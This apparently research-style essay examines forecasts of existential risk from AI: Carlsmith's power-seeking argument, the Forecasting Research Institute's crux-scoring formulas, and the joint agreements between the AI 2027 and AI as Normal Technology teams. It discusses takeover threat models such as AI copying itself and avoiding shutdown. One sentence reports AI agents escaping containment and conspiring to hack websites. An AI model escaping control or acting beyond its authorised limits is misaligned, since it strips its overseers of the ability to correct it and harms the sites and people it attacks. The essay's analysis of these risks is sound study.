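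The superforecasters gave premise 6 a median of 40%, less than half of Carlsmith's figure. The median does not show their reasons, and some may have pictured a milder loss of power than he did. Still, a worried reviewer and a dismissive one had agreed almost exactly on this premise, and people from outside the field mostly did not accept it. They could rate it only because Carlsmith had written it down. He seems to have been aware that the people around him could skew his view, since he wrote that those he talks to most about AI risk are "*heavily* selected for being concerned", and that he had tried to allow for this but found it difficult.

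A premise that researchers agree on can still get little attention once it is on the list. If an analyst keeps Carlsmith's other five figures and varies disempowerment between 20% and 95%, the overall risk ranges from 2.6% to 12%. Varying catastrophe instead between 70% and 98%, the range of the eight high ratings, moves the risk only from 3.8% to 5.3%. Anyone choosing what to study by its effect on the total would leave catastrophe until last, although the argument fails completely if that premise is false.

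### The problem with multiplying

Nate Soares, then the head of MIRI, thought Carlsmith's estimate was much too low and partly blamed his method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares rated the three premises of a shorter version of the argument at 85%, 95% and 95%, which gives 77%. He suspected that even this was too low because he had not fully allowed for the "multi-stage fallacy", the tendency to make a conclusion look unlikely by splitting it into many steps.

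Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's steps can make its conclusion look too unlikely, for several reasons. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step pulls the total down. Six steps at 90% give 53%, and ten give 35%. People may also estimate a later step without fully assuming that the earlier ones are true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that governments will mishandle a first AI disaster, and a 40% chance that they will mishandle a second. Multiplying gives 16%. But governments that failed the first time are probably not very competent, and if that raises the chance of a second failure to 80%, the answer is 32%. Finally, the conclusion might come true without every step happening. Soares thought the argument should run the other way, with survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right.

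Some of the reviewers' answers fit this worry. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44%, well below his overall estimate of 65%, and he cited the fallacy as one reason for the difference. Ben Garfinkel's multiply to 0.4%, which surprised him because he would have guessed a couple of percent. He thought the format might have lowered his answer even if the argument really does have that many steps.

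Carlsmith had discussed these problems in the report. He replied that an argument with very few steps can hide how many things have to be true, and that some conclusions do depend on many conditions. He added a percentage point or two for routes his premises did not cover. He also restated the argument with three premises, and again in terms of things going well, and got about 5% each time. He admitted that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

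The dispute matters here because a thorough search for shared premises makes the list longer. If a mapper adds ten agreed premises and everyone rates each at 98%, the overall estimate falls by 18%, even if people would have rated them at 99.9% after some thought. The mapper can avoid this by using the full list to look for weak steps and a shorter one to calculate the risk.

### Premises inside the premises

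A written-out argument can still hide assumptions in the support for its steps. Thorstad sees another gap in the usual case for premises 3 and 4, besides the one between finding power useful and seeking it. The argument also depends on the claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that agents are likely to seek so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

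Thorstad thinks the word "misaligned" makes the gap easy to miss. On common definitions, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. It is easy to believe that developers will deploy systems that are misaligned in this sense, but the argument needs systems that care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighs disempowerment. Carlsmith's premises 4 and 5 do specify a degree, so Thorstad's criticism applies more to the reasons people give for believing those premises than to the premises themselves.

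Carlsmith had tried not to rely on the idea of AI systems as utility maximisers, but told Soares he expected that "similar background concepts/assumptions are sneaking in at various points". Soares used his own concept of a dangerous AI system throughout instead of Carlsmith's definition, so their figures are for slightly different claims.

Researchers have begun to use language models to find steps that people leave out of their arguments. Meyer (2025), in *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, built a system that converts written arguments into networks of linked probabilities and tried it on Carlsmith's argument. Meyer says that the system makes implicit assumptions explicit and cuts weeks of work to minutes, but that the extraction is imperfect and the testing preliminary.

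Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for unstated premises on a larger scale, using several language models to reconstruct the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI that guests had expressed on the Lex Fridman podcast. For 76% of the conclusions, the reasoning needed at least one premise the speaker had not stated. Speakers left 43% of value judgements and 40% of definitions unstated, compared with 9% of claims about current facts. Koçak and colleagues suggest that speakers regard unstated premises as self-evident, perhaps wrongly.

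Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 sampled reconstructions of arguments. But a premise that a model adds to make an argument coherent may not be one the speaker had in mind. Yampolskiy, for example, compared controlling superintelligence forever to keeping a very complex program free of bugs for a century or more, and the models added the premise that nobody has ever maintained such a program. That is a reasonable guess, but other premises could fill the gap.

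Koçak and colleagues used the premises they recovered to study disagreement. They paired optimists with pessimists and looked for incompatible claims about the same proposition, most of which concerned causes and forecasts. They mention agreement only in passing, as when they note that Yampolskiy and LeCun both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They could use the same data to count the unstated premises that appear on both sides, which would give a first list of candidate shared assumptions.

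## What did worried and sceptical forecasters turn out to share?

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spend eight weeks looking for their cruxes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full results. Besides mapping the cruxes, the researchers calculated how much the answer to each question would change people's minds. Their formulas show why a search for cruxes misses premises that both sides accept. The researchers also asked about more than cruxes, and so found some views that the two sides shared.

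### Eight weeks of argument

The researchers recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts in a relevant field. In an earlier tournament, each sceptic had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended or approved them.

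In this study, an existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. This is narrower than Carlsmith's definition, because humanity could permanently lose control to AI systems without the outcome counting as a catastrophe in this study. One concerned participant lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but people survive.

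Participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each of them had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Together with the researchers, they proposed about 250 cruxes, nearly all about events that might happen by 2030. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 quick questions, which took about ten minutes each, and 4 in-depth questions, which took about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened. The researchers used those answers to calculate the probability of catastrophe if it did not happen.

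The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI more seriously shortly after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding probably does not explain why so few people changed their minds. At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side. The concerned group and the sceptics each described the other's case in a way that mostly matched what the other group had written.

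### How to score a crux

Value of information measures how far a person expects the answer to a question to change their own belief. Call the catastrophe U and the candidate crux C. The formula uses a standard measure of the distance between a new probability, a, and an old one, b:

K(a, b) = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The logarithms are to base 10. The value of information is then the average distance the person expects to move:

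VOI = P(C) × K(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × K(P(U given not C), P(U))

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI systems will be copying themselves and avoiding shutdown by 2030. If they were, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%, which implies that she would lower it to 15.7% if they weren't. For her, the value of information from learning whether AI systems do this is 0.0045. Rosenberg and colleagues divide this by the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which is the most she could learn. The result is about 2%. They calculate these values with logarithms because many of the forecasts were tiny, and they thought a move from 0.1% to 0.2% was often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

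Value of discrimination measures how far the answer is expected to change the gap between two people. The gap between estimates a and b is D = K(a, b) + K(b, a), and the formula is:

VOD = D now − [p × D if C happens + (1 − p) × D if C does not happen]

Because the two people may disagree about how likely C is, p is the geometric mean of their odds on C, converted back into a probability. A crux with a positive score is convergent, meaning it should bring the two people closer together, and one with a negative score is divergent, meaning it should drive them further apart.

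The strongest convergent crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". For the median pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, the question would remove 5.35% of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues report that this would shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, but they calculated this by taking 5.35% off the original gap, although the percentage comes from a logarithmic scale. Weighting the two possible gaps directly, one for each answer, gives about 21.7 points, so by either method the question would close the gap by about one point.

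Most of this narrowing comes from the case in which METR does not find the abilities. The concerned participant's forecast would then fall to 19.4%, while the sceptic's would hardly change. If METR did find them, the gap would grow to about 30 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic only slightly more.

In its summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute says that no single question is likely to settle a large disagreement between two people. If they knew of a question whose answer would soon make them agree, each could already guess the answer, and they would disagree less today. This is reasonable, but it applies only to their disagreement with each other, and both could still be badly wrong about something else.

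### Why a shared premise scores nothing

Suppose two people agree that a catastrophe requires both A and B, and that neither makes the other more likely. Both give A a 95% chance. The worried one gives B a 60% chance and the sceptical one gives it 5%. The table shows how likely each would think the catastrophe is after learning whether one of the two premises is true.

| What they learn | Worried | Sceptical | Gap in points |
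|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 57% | 4.75% | 52.25 |
| A is true | 60% | 5% | 55 |
| A is false | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| B is true | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| B is false | 0% | 0% | 0 |

B is a perfect crux because either answer would end the disagreement. If A is false, the whole argument fails and both people should drop their estimates to zero, but learning whether A is true doesn't change the expected gap between them. There is a 95% chance that the gap grows to 55 points and a 5% chance that it disappears, so the expected gap is 0.95 × 55, or 52.25 points, the same as now. On the institute's logarithmic measure, B scores 100% and A scores −2%, which makes A a very slightly divergent crux.

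The same thing happens with any claim to which two people give the same probability. A person's present estimate is the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If two people use the same weights, the average signed difference between their later estimates equals the difference between their present ones, so the expected size of the gap can stay the same or grow, but it can't shrink. This is also true on the logarithmic scale.

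Even if both people gave A only a 50% chance, the expected gap in points would still not change, and the logarithmic score would fall to −19%. A premise that both think is 50% likely to be true, and on which the whole catastrophe depends, would be excellent to investigate, but a search for convergent cruxes would rank it near the bottom.

Three of the study's questions show the pattern, because the two groups gave them the same median probability. Both medians were 20% that Democrats and Republicans would split sharply over AI as a political priority, 5% that at least 15% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem, and 5% that researchers would have a theoretical solution to alignment that most careful people accept. For the median pair, the three questions scored 0%, −1.5% and −2.0%, respectively.

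Value of information is better at picking up shared premises because it is calculated for one person at a time. In the two-premise example, learning about A scores 6.4% of the maximum for the worried person and 1.3% for the sceptic. In the real study, the median concerned participant's own best question scored 5.3%, so A would have been a strong candidate. But someone would have had to propose it, and participants were looking for questions that explained why they disagreed.

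### What both groups expected

One participant suggested a survey on longer-term outcomes, which revealed some of the agreement. It covered "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that someone would develop it by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. This prediction is close to the first of Carlsmith's six premises, but with a later deadline.

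The survey also asked about a group of severe harms from AI: human extinction, a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, or a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 out of 10. The medians were as follows.

| When the harm happens | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

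From the last row, Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the concerned group gave a 40% chance of severe harm within a thousand years and the sceptics 30%. The sceptics' first three rows add up to about 40% instead, because medians don't have to be consistent with one another, but the groups are close on either reading.

The two groups may still have been imagining different things. For the period before 2100, the concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would cause extinction intentionally, against 0.02% among sceptics. Sceptics gave a 4% chance that people would deliberately use AI to make life miserable, for example through a worldwide surveillance state, against 2% in the concerned group. The median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among sceptics, and three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". Sceptics expected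 powerful AI by 2100 but the loss of human control only centuries later. They explained the gap by saying that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

It is hard to say whether participants knew about this agreement beforehand, because the researchers didn't ask either group to predict the other's answers. Some evidently knew part of it. A sceptic with the alias James told a concerned participant on a call that he would see the risk quite differently if the question covered the next few centuries. Several sceptics also said that they found their own low estimates worryingly high. But the researchers' digest of how concerned participants described the sceptics' best arguments leaves out one of the main ones, that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction,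 even if it arrives eventually. Participants had room for only three arguments each, so the omission is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of them thought the sceptics were dismissing the danger, when the sceptics mostly expected it to come later.

The survey therefore probably corrected a mistaken impression for some participants. It did not reveal an unstated assumption, since people could give their view as soon as someone asked, and a few had already volunteered it.

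### Arguments with many steps

Rosenberg and colleagues think the deepest disagreement went beyond AI. Sceptics distrusted multi-step theoretical arguments and wanted real demonstrations of danger. They also tended to assume by default that the world changes slowly. The concerned group gave more weight to theory and thought the frequency of similar past events was a poor guide to a technology this unusual. They started from the view that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did to large mammals on most continents.

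These attitudes affected whom people trusted. The concerned group's most informative question about events before 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. The question about alignment researchers was also the most divergent crux in the study. For its median pair, the gap was expected to widen from 30 points to about 33.

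One participant, Teshi, said the two sides arrange the same kind of argument differently. Sceptics multiply the probabilities of all the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiply the probabilities of all the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive, and both get a small number. Soares had objected to Carlsmith's estimate in much the same way.

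Both groups accepted that a long chain of specific events is unlikely. This may be the closest the study comes to finding an unexamined shared premise. Each side used it to support its own view, and the researchers list it under both groups' beliefs in a section about how they differ. The premise can fail, because a long chain can be quite likely if its steps tend to happen together. For example, governments that mishandle one AI disaster may well mishandle the next. Similarly, an AI system that avoids one kind of failure may well avoid others. If participants had recognised that they shared this premise, they might have spent less time on which list of steps was right and more on how strongly the steps are connected.

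Both groups also agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. Sceptics saw it as extraordinary to claim that AI will kill everyone when humanity has lasted hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants saw it as extraordinary to claim that people will go on living safely alongside something much smarter than they are.

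### How far to trust the numbers

Nobody has shown that people can forecast technology many decades ahead, and most research on forecasting covers periods of two years or less. Conditional forecasts are harder still, since nobody can score them properly if the condition is never met. Concerned participants spent ten minutes considering what they would think if AI caused two disasters, the second worse than the first, and their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 37%. After an hour on a similar question, it was 17%, lower than their initial estimate.

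People also seem to be poor at predicting their own reactions. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely change their minds, but a few of them lowered their estimates substantially during the project because politicians were paying attention to AI. The researchers dropped 13 of 647 sets of forecasts because they were contradictory or looked like mistakes. They also tested how much their rankings depended on which 11 people were in each group, and found that most questions could not be reliably ranked against one another. The METR question was among the few that stayed near the top of the concerned group's list.

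Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Conditional forecasting is first on his list of abilities they have yet to prove. If they can do it, researchers could use them to score thousands of candidate premises with little effort, including ones that no participant thought worth spending an hour on.

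### Errors in the same direction

The sceptics had come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics made predictions and tried to persuade one another. The AI experts were much more worried than the superforecasters, giving a median 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, against 0.38%. The two groups often agreed about the near future, though, and some of their shared predictions have since proved wrong.

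The median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. It happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability each group had assigned to this result and to three scores on tests of language models.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
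|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better, but both groups had thought each of these results less likely than not, despite having had warning. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, a 2023 essay, an earlier set of forecasts for MATH and MMLU had already turned out far too low by the summer of 2022.

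Both groups of forecasters were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, and the experts were further off. So a general belief that the world changes slowly can't fully explain why they underestimated AI progress.

The results also don't show which side is right about extinction. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across the 38 questions that had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk.

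Later forecasts were often too low as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters expected AI to reliably complete tasks that take a person three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September.

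Forecasts were furthest off on original mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

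Some forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in another survey was almost exactly right about FrontierMath at the end of 2025 (40%, against an actual 40.7%), though 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. The most worried forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed predicted in their own scenario, in which AI becomes superintelligent over the course of 2027. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. Underestimating AI was common among both sceptics and experts but not universal, and Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on jobs or economic growth so far.

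Todd also identified some of his own assumptions by comparing forecasts with what happened, without a survey or a debate with a sceptic. He had given too much weight to the possibility that progress would slow to its pace before 2024, and he had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having original insights. He had also read test scores on the wrong scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. These are plausibly unexamined premises, and the people who forecast too little progress may have shared some of them.

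### Why a crux search would miss the error

In 2022, a search for cruxes would have given almost no weight to the possibility that everyone was underestimating the pace of AI progress. For example, the two groups put the probability of AI winning an olympiad gold in 2025 at 2.3% and 8.6%, which the institute's formula combines into a compromise probability of about 4.5%. In the expected gap, the gold that AI did win would have had a weight of about 4.5%, and the alternative of no gold about 95.5%. The question would have scored poorly even if an early gold would have changed everyone's view of AI risk.

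The 2023 study contains a similar case. On one quick question, both groups thought AI was unlikely to solve novel mathematics problems by 2030, with medians of 10% for the concerned group and 20% for the sceptics. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. The question had been slightly divergent, at −1.6%, and no one had a reason to spend an hour on it.

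The error about mathematics may have had little effect on the forecasts of extinction. If AI did solve such problems, the median concerned participant would put the risk at 20%, slightly below the group's starting point, and the median sceptic would stay at about 0.1%. But participants considered the question in isolation and for ten minutes at most. Forecasters who misjudge the general speed of AI will be surprised by many milestones at once, and Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how anyone would react to several surprises together. Speed is central to the sceptics' case because much of their confidence about this century rests on 2100 being too soon.

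As a partial remedy, Rosenberg and colleagues list "red flags" and "green flags" alongside the scores. These are events that would greatly raise or lower a group's estimate if they happened, however unlikely the group thinks they are. For example, the sceptics' median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two large and escalating disasters by 2030, although the median sceptic gave that a chance of only about 0.25%. Researchers could likewise ask both sides how far their estimates would move if a step in an argument turned out to be false, regardless of how sure they are of it. In the two-premise example, A would then rank as high as B, because both people's estimates would fall to zero if either premise were false.

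## What happens when opponents list their agreements?

In November 2025, two teams that had published opposite accounts of the future of AI released a joint list of eleven points they agreed on. Researchers looking for cruxes set aside the claims both sides accept, so a list like this is a good place to look for shared premises. A year later, events have also tested some of the forecasts on the list.

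### The two positions

The first team, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), predicts in *AI 2027* that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. They present this as a detailed story in which AI goes from writing all of a leading company's code to superintelligence during 2027. The story has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. The team offers it as a prediction, not a recommendation.

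Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect change on that scale to take decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the view that it resembles a separate species. *Lab vs. Life*, a summary that both men reviewed in draft, explains their reasoning. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and then organisations and laws adjust. Progress at the early stages depends on lessons from the later ones. In three hours, the game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human because it could practise against itself, but self-driving cars have needed two decades of trials on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to go on supervising AI, and doubt that it will far outdo trained humans at tasks such as predicting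 elections, where much of the outcome is chance.

### Eleven points

The list grew out of a failed search for disagreements. In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, tried to find strongly held disagreements about the next few years at a two-day workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) recall in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* that they "were all quite surprised when the effort failed". They still disagreed wildly about the long run.

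Carlini then drafted a list from his conversations with both teams, and they rewrote it until everyone was satisfied. The magazine Asterisk published the result. The first five points are mainly forecasts:

1. Until strong AGI arrives, AI will be a normal technology. It will mostly serve as a tool, won't be able to work alone for long periods, and will spread through the economy gradually.
2. Strong AGI, if someone developed and deployed it in the next decade, would not be a normal technology.
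3. AI will soon match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks, possibly by 2027 or 2028.
4. AI may still fail at everyday tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029. Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
5. AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.

The other six mostly concern policy:

6. Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.
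7. AI must not control critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making.
8. Developers should be open about their safety measures, independent auditors should test their systems, and whistleblowers need stronger protection.
9. Governments need enough expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
10. It is generally good for AI products to spread through the economy.
11. A secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI out of public view, would be dangerous.

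The two teams use "strong AGI" to mean AI that can learn, adapt, cooperate and work on its own at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

### One sentence, two reasons

Point 2 commits the teams to very little, because it nearly follows from the definition of strong AGI. People can usually move to new tasks when a machine takes over their old ones, but strong AGI would by definition be better than people at switching tasks too.

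The two teams also disagree about how strong AGI would arrive. The *AI 2027* team expects it to come out of a laboratory, more likely than not within a decade, once AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a laboratory can produce it, because they regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, which developers could reach only through long experience of real-world use. If it were deployed within ten years, they would accept that their view had failed or was no longer useful. So only the *AI 2027* team thinks the scenario in point 2 is likely.

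Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that people can control AI without aligning it, and that doing so does not look particularly hard. The *AI 2027* team agrees only about weaker systems. It expects other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which would make alignment essential. Both can endorse a statement against relying on alignment alone, even though they disagree about whether the other defences will last.

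The opponents agree on point 7 but disagree about whether people will follow it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction". *Lab vs. Life* says the prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and the prescription is to resist the temptation to take humans out of the loop. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of gradual change therefore depends partly on people following advice like point 7, which the characters in the *AI 2027* scenario quickly ignore.

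Other points are true on a very wide range of views. "At least as big a deal as the internet" sets only a minimum, and the *AI 2027* team expects something more important than any previous technology to follow soon after. The teams also agreed only that none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't book flights reliably in 2029. Opposed teams will tend to choose broad wording like this when both must sign the text.

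### What was new

Much of the list repeats views that at least one team had already published. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and recommended testing systems before deployment, monitoring them and limiting what they can do. The *AI 2027* team's prediction about the Industrial Revolution goes well beyond point 5. Point 11 is newer for Narayanan and Kapoor, who had barely mentioned self-improving AI in their original essay because they doubt that it would lead to superintelligence. They could still agree that developing it in secret would be dangerous.

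The list also corrected mistaken impressions. The workshop participants were surprised to disagree less about the near term than they had expected. The two teams' readers were more mistaken. Many people took the title *AI 2027* as a firm date, but in November 2025 three members of the team gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Ten days after the joint essay appeared, the team added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year and that its medians had been somewhat later. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly complained of being taken for sceptics, and said that only people inside the Silicon Valley bubble could see them that way.

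Readers could notice the overlap without the workshop. *On different worldviews*, a blog post by someone closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's side, compares the two camps' published writings and concludes that the camps differ less in concrete predictions than in worldview.

The list plausibly contains one premise that its authors did not examine. Under point 4 they wrote that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". They put this beside the forecast about strong AGI, as if AI would make original discoveries only once it could do nearly everything else, but gave no argument for that order. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued elsewhere that new knowledge will often require experiments on people or organisations, such as drug trials, which societies rightly limit. That is a good reason to expect slow progress in medicine or economics, but mathematicians can prove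 theorems without such experiments.

### The forecasts a year later

| Joint forecast | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI cannot independently discover new science in early 2029 | Failed in mathematics, open in experimental science |
| Strong AGI probably does not arrive before 2029 | Open, but one team has largely abandoned it |
| Before strong AGI, automation does not speed up research dramatically | Under strain |
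| Before strong AGI, AI cannot work alone for long periods | Under strain |
| AI saturates most existing benchmarks, possibly by 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| People still do most jobs in early 2029 | Holding so far |
| AI may still fail at everyday tasks at the end of 2029 | Too early to tell |

By September 2026, the Navier–Stokes solution had already refuted the forecast about science, more than two years early. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that in November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The first version of the proof had 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Bauschard (2026) describes in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* how Anthropic and OpenAI posted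 rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about computational complexity within five hours of each other.

The word "independently" is a poor defence of the forecast. The joint essay does not define it, so someone could argue that the forecast still holds because Alpoge worked with Claude and people generally choose the problems. But that reading gives up what most readers would have learned from the forecast. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even very sceptical computer scientists named the Millennium Problems as the point at which to start panicking. He has little patience with people who now pick a new milestone each time AI reaches the last one.

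The word matters more outside mathematics. Bauschard's other examples from the same week include a physicist who spent months developing a proposal about quantum gravity with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a historian who used the same model to name the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook. A person led the work in both cases. None of these examples involved a laboratory, where Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow experiments is strongest.

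Aaronson also mentions AI agents that escaped containment and conspired to hack websites, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast that AI would remain a tool that cannot work alone for long periods. The two teams never defined "long periods", so it is unclear whether this forecast has failed outright. The forecasts about benchmarks and jobs have been more accurate, since FrontierMath scores have risen and AI has had little effect on employment so far.

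The *AI 2027* team has changed its mind substantially since signing the list. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, citing faster progress in coding agents, including the release of Claude Opus 4.6. An automated coder arrives when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

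The largest change came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that about 80% of the speed-up was due to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4%. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher", which would let a company do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI, will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

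They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That milestone is close to the joint essay's strong AGI, and its chance of arriving before 2029 must be at least as high. Most of the team therefore probably no longer think strong AGI is unlikely before 2029. The new forecast depends heavily on METR's report, and the team wrote it quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Other methods they tried mostly gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028.

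Their policy proposals have also moved beyond the joint list. None of its eleven points calls for slowing AI down, but Lifland and colleagues now call it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially "pace" frontier development. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, had already published proposals in August for pacing American companies, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

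### Why a middle ground is hard to find

Before this evidence appeared, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their September 2025 guide that a sudden breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, just as disappointment with GPT-5 should not make anyone more favourable to it. They expect AI's effects to be slow because habits, organisations and laws change slowly, however fast the technology improves, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not contradict their view.

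However, they did sign a forecast about what AI would be able to do, and it was wrong. They also concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems build better successors. By their own standard, METR's estimate should worry them more than any theorem. Their own research has focused on reliability, and their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, lists a February 2026 paper with Stephan Rabanser on measuring the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably.

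The guide also explains why Narayanan and Kapoor distrust attempts to find a position halfway between the two teams. They describe a worldview as a tight bundle of assumptions, predictions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence, each of which supports the others. In their account, someone who combines pieces of both worldviews may end up contradicting themselves, and it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. For example, members of the *AI 2027* team asked them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, and saw their lack of a concrete scenario as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor think that writing such scenarios only makes sense to people who already share the *AI 2027* view.

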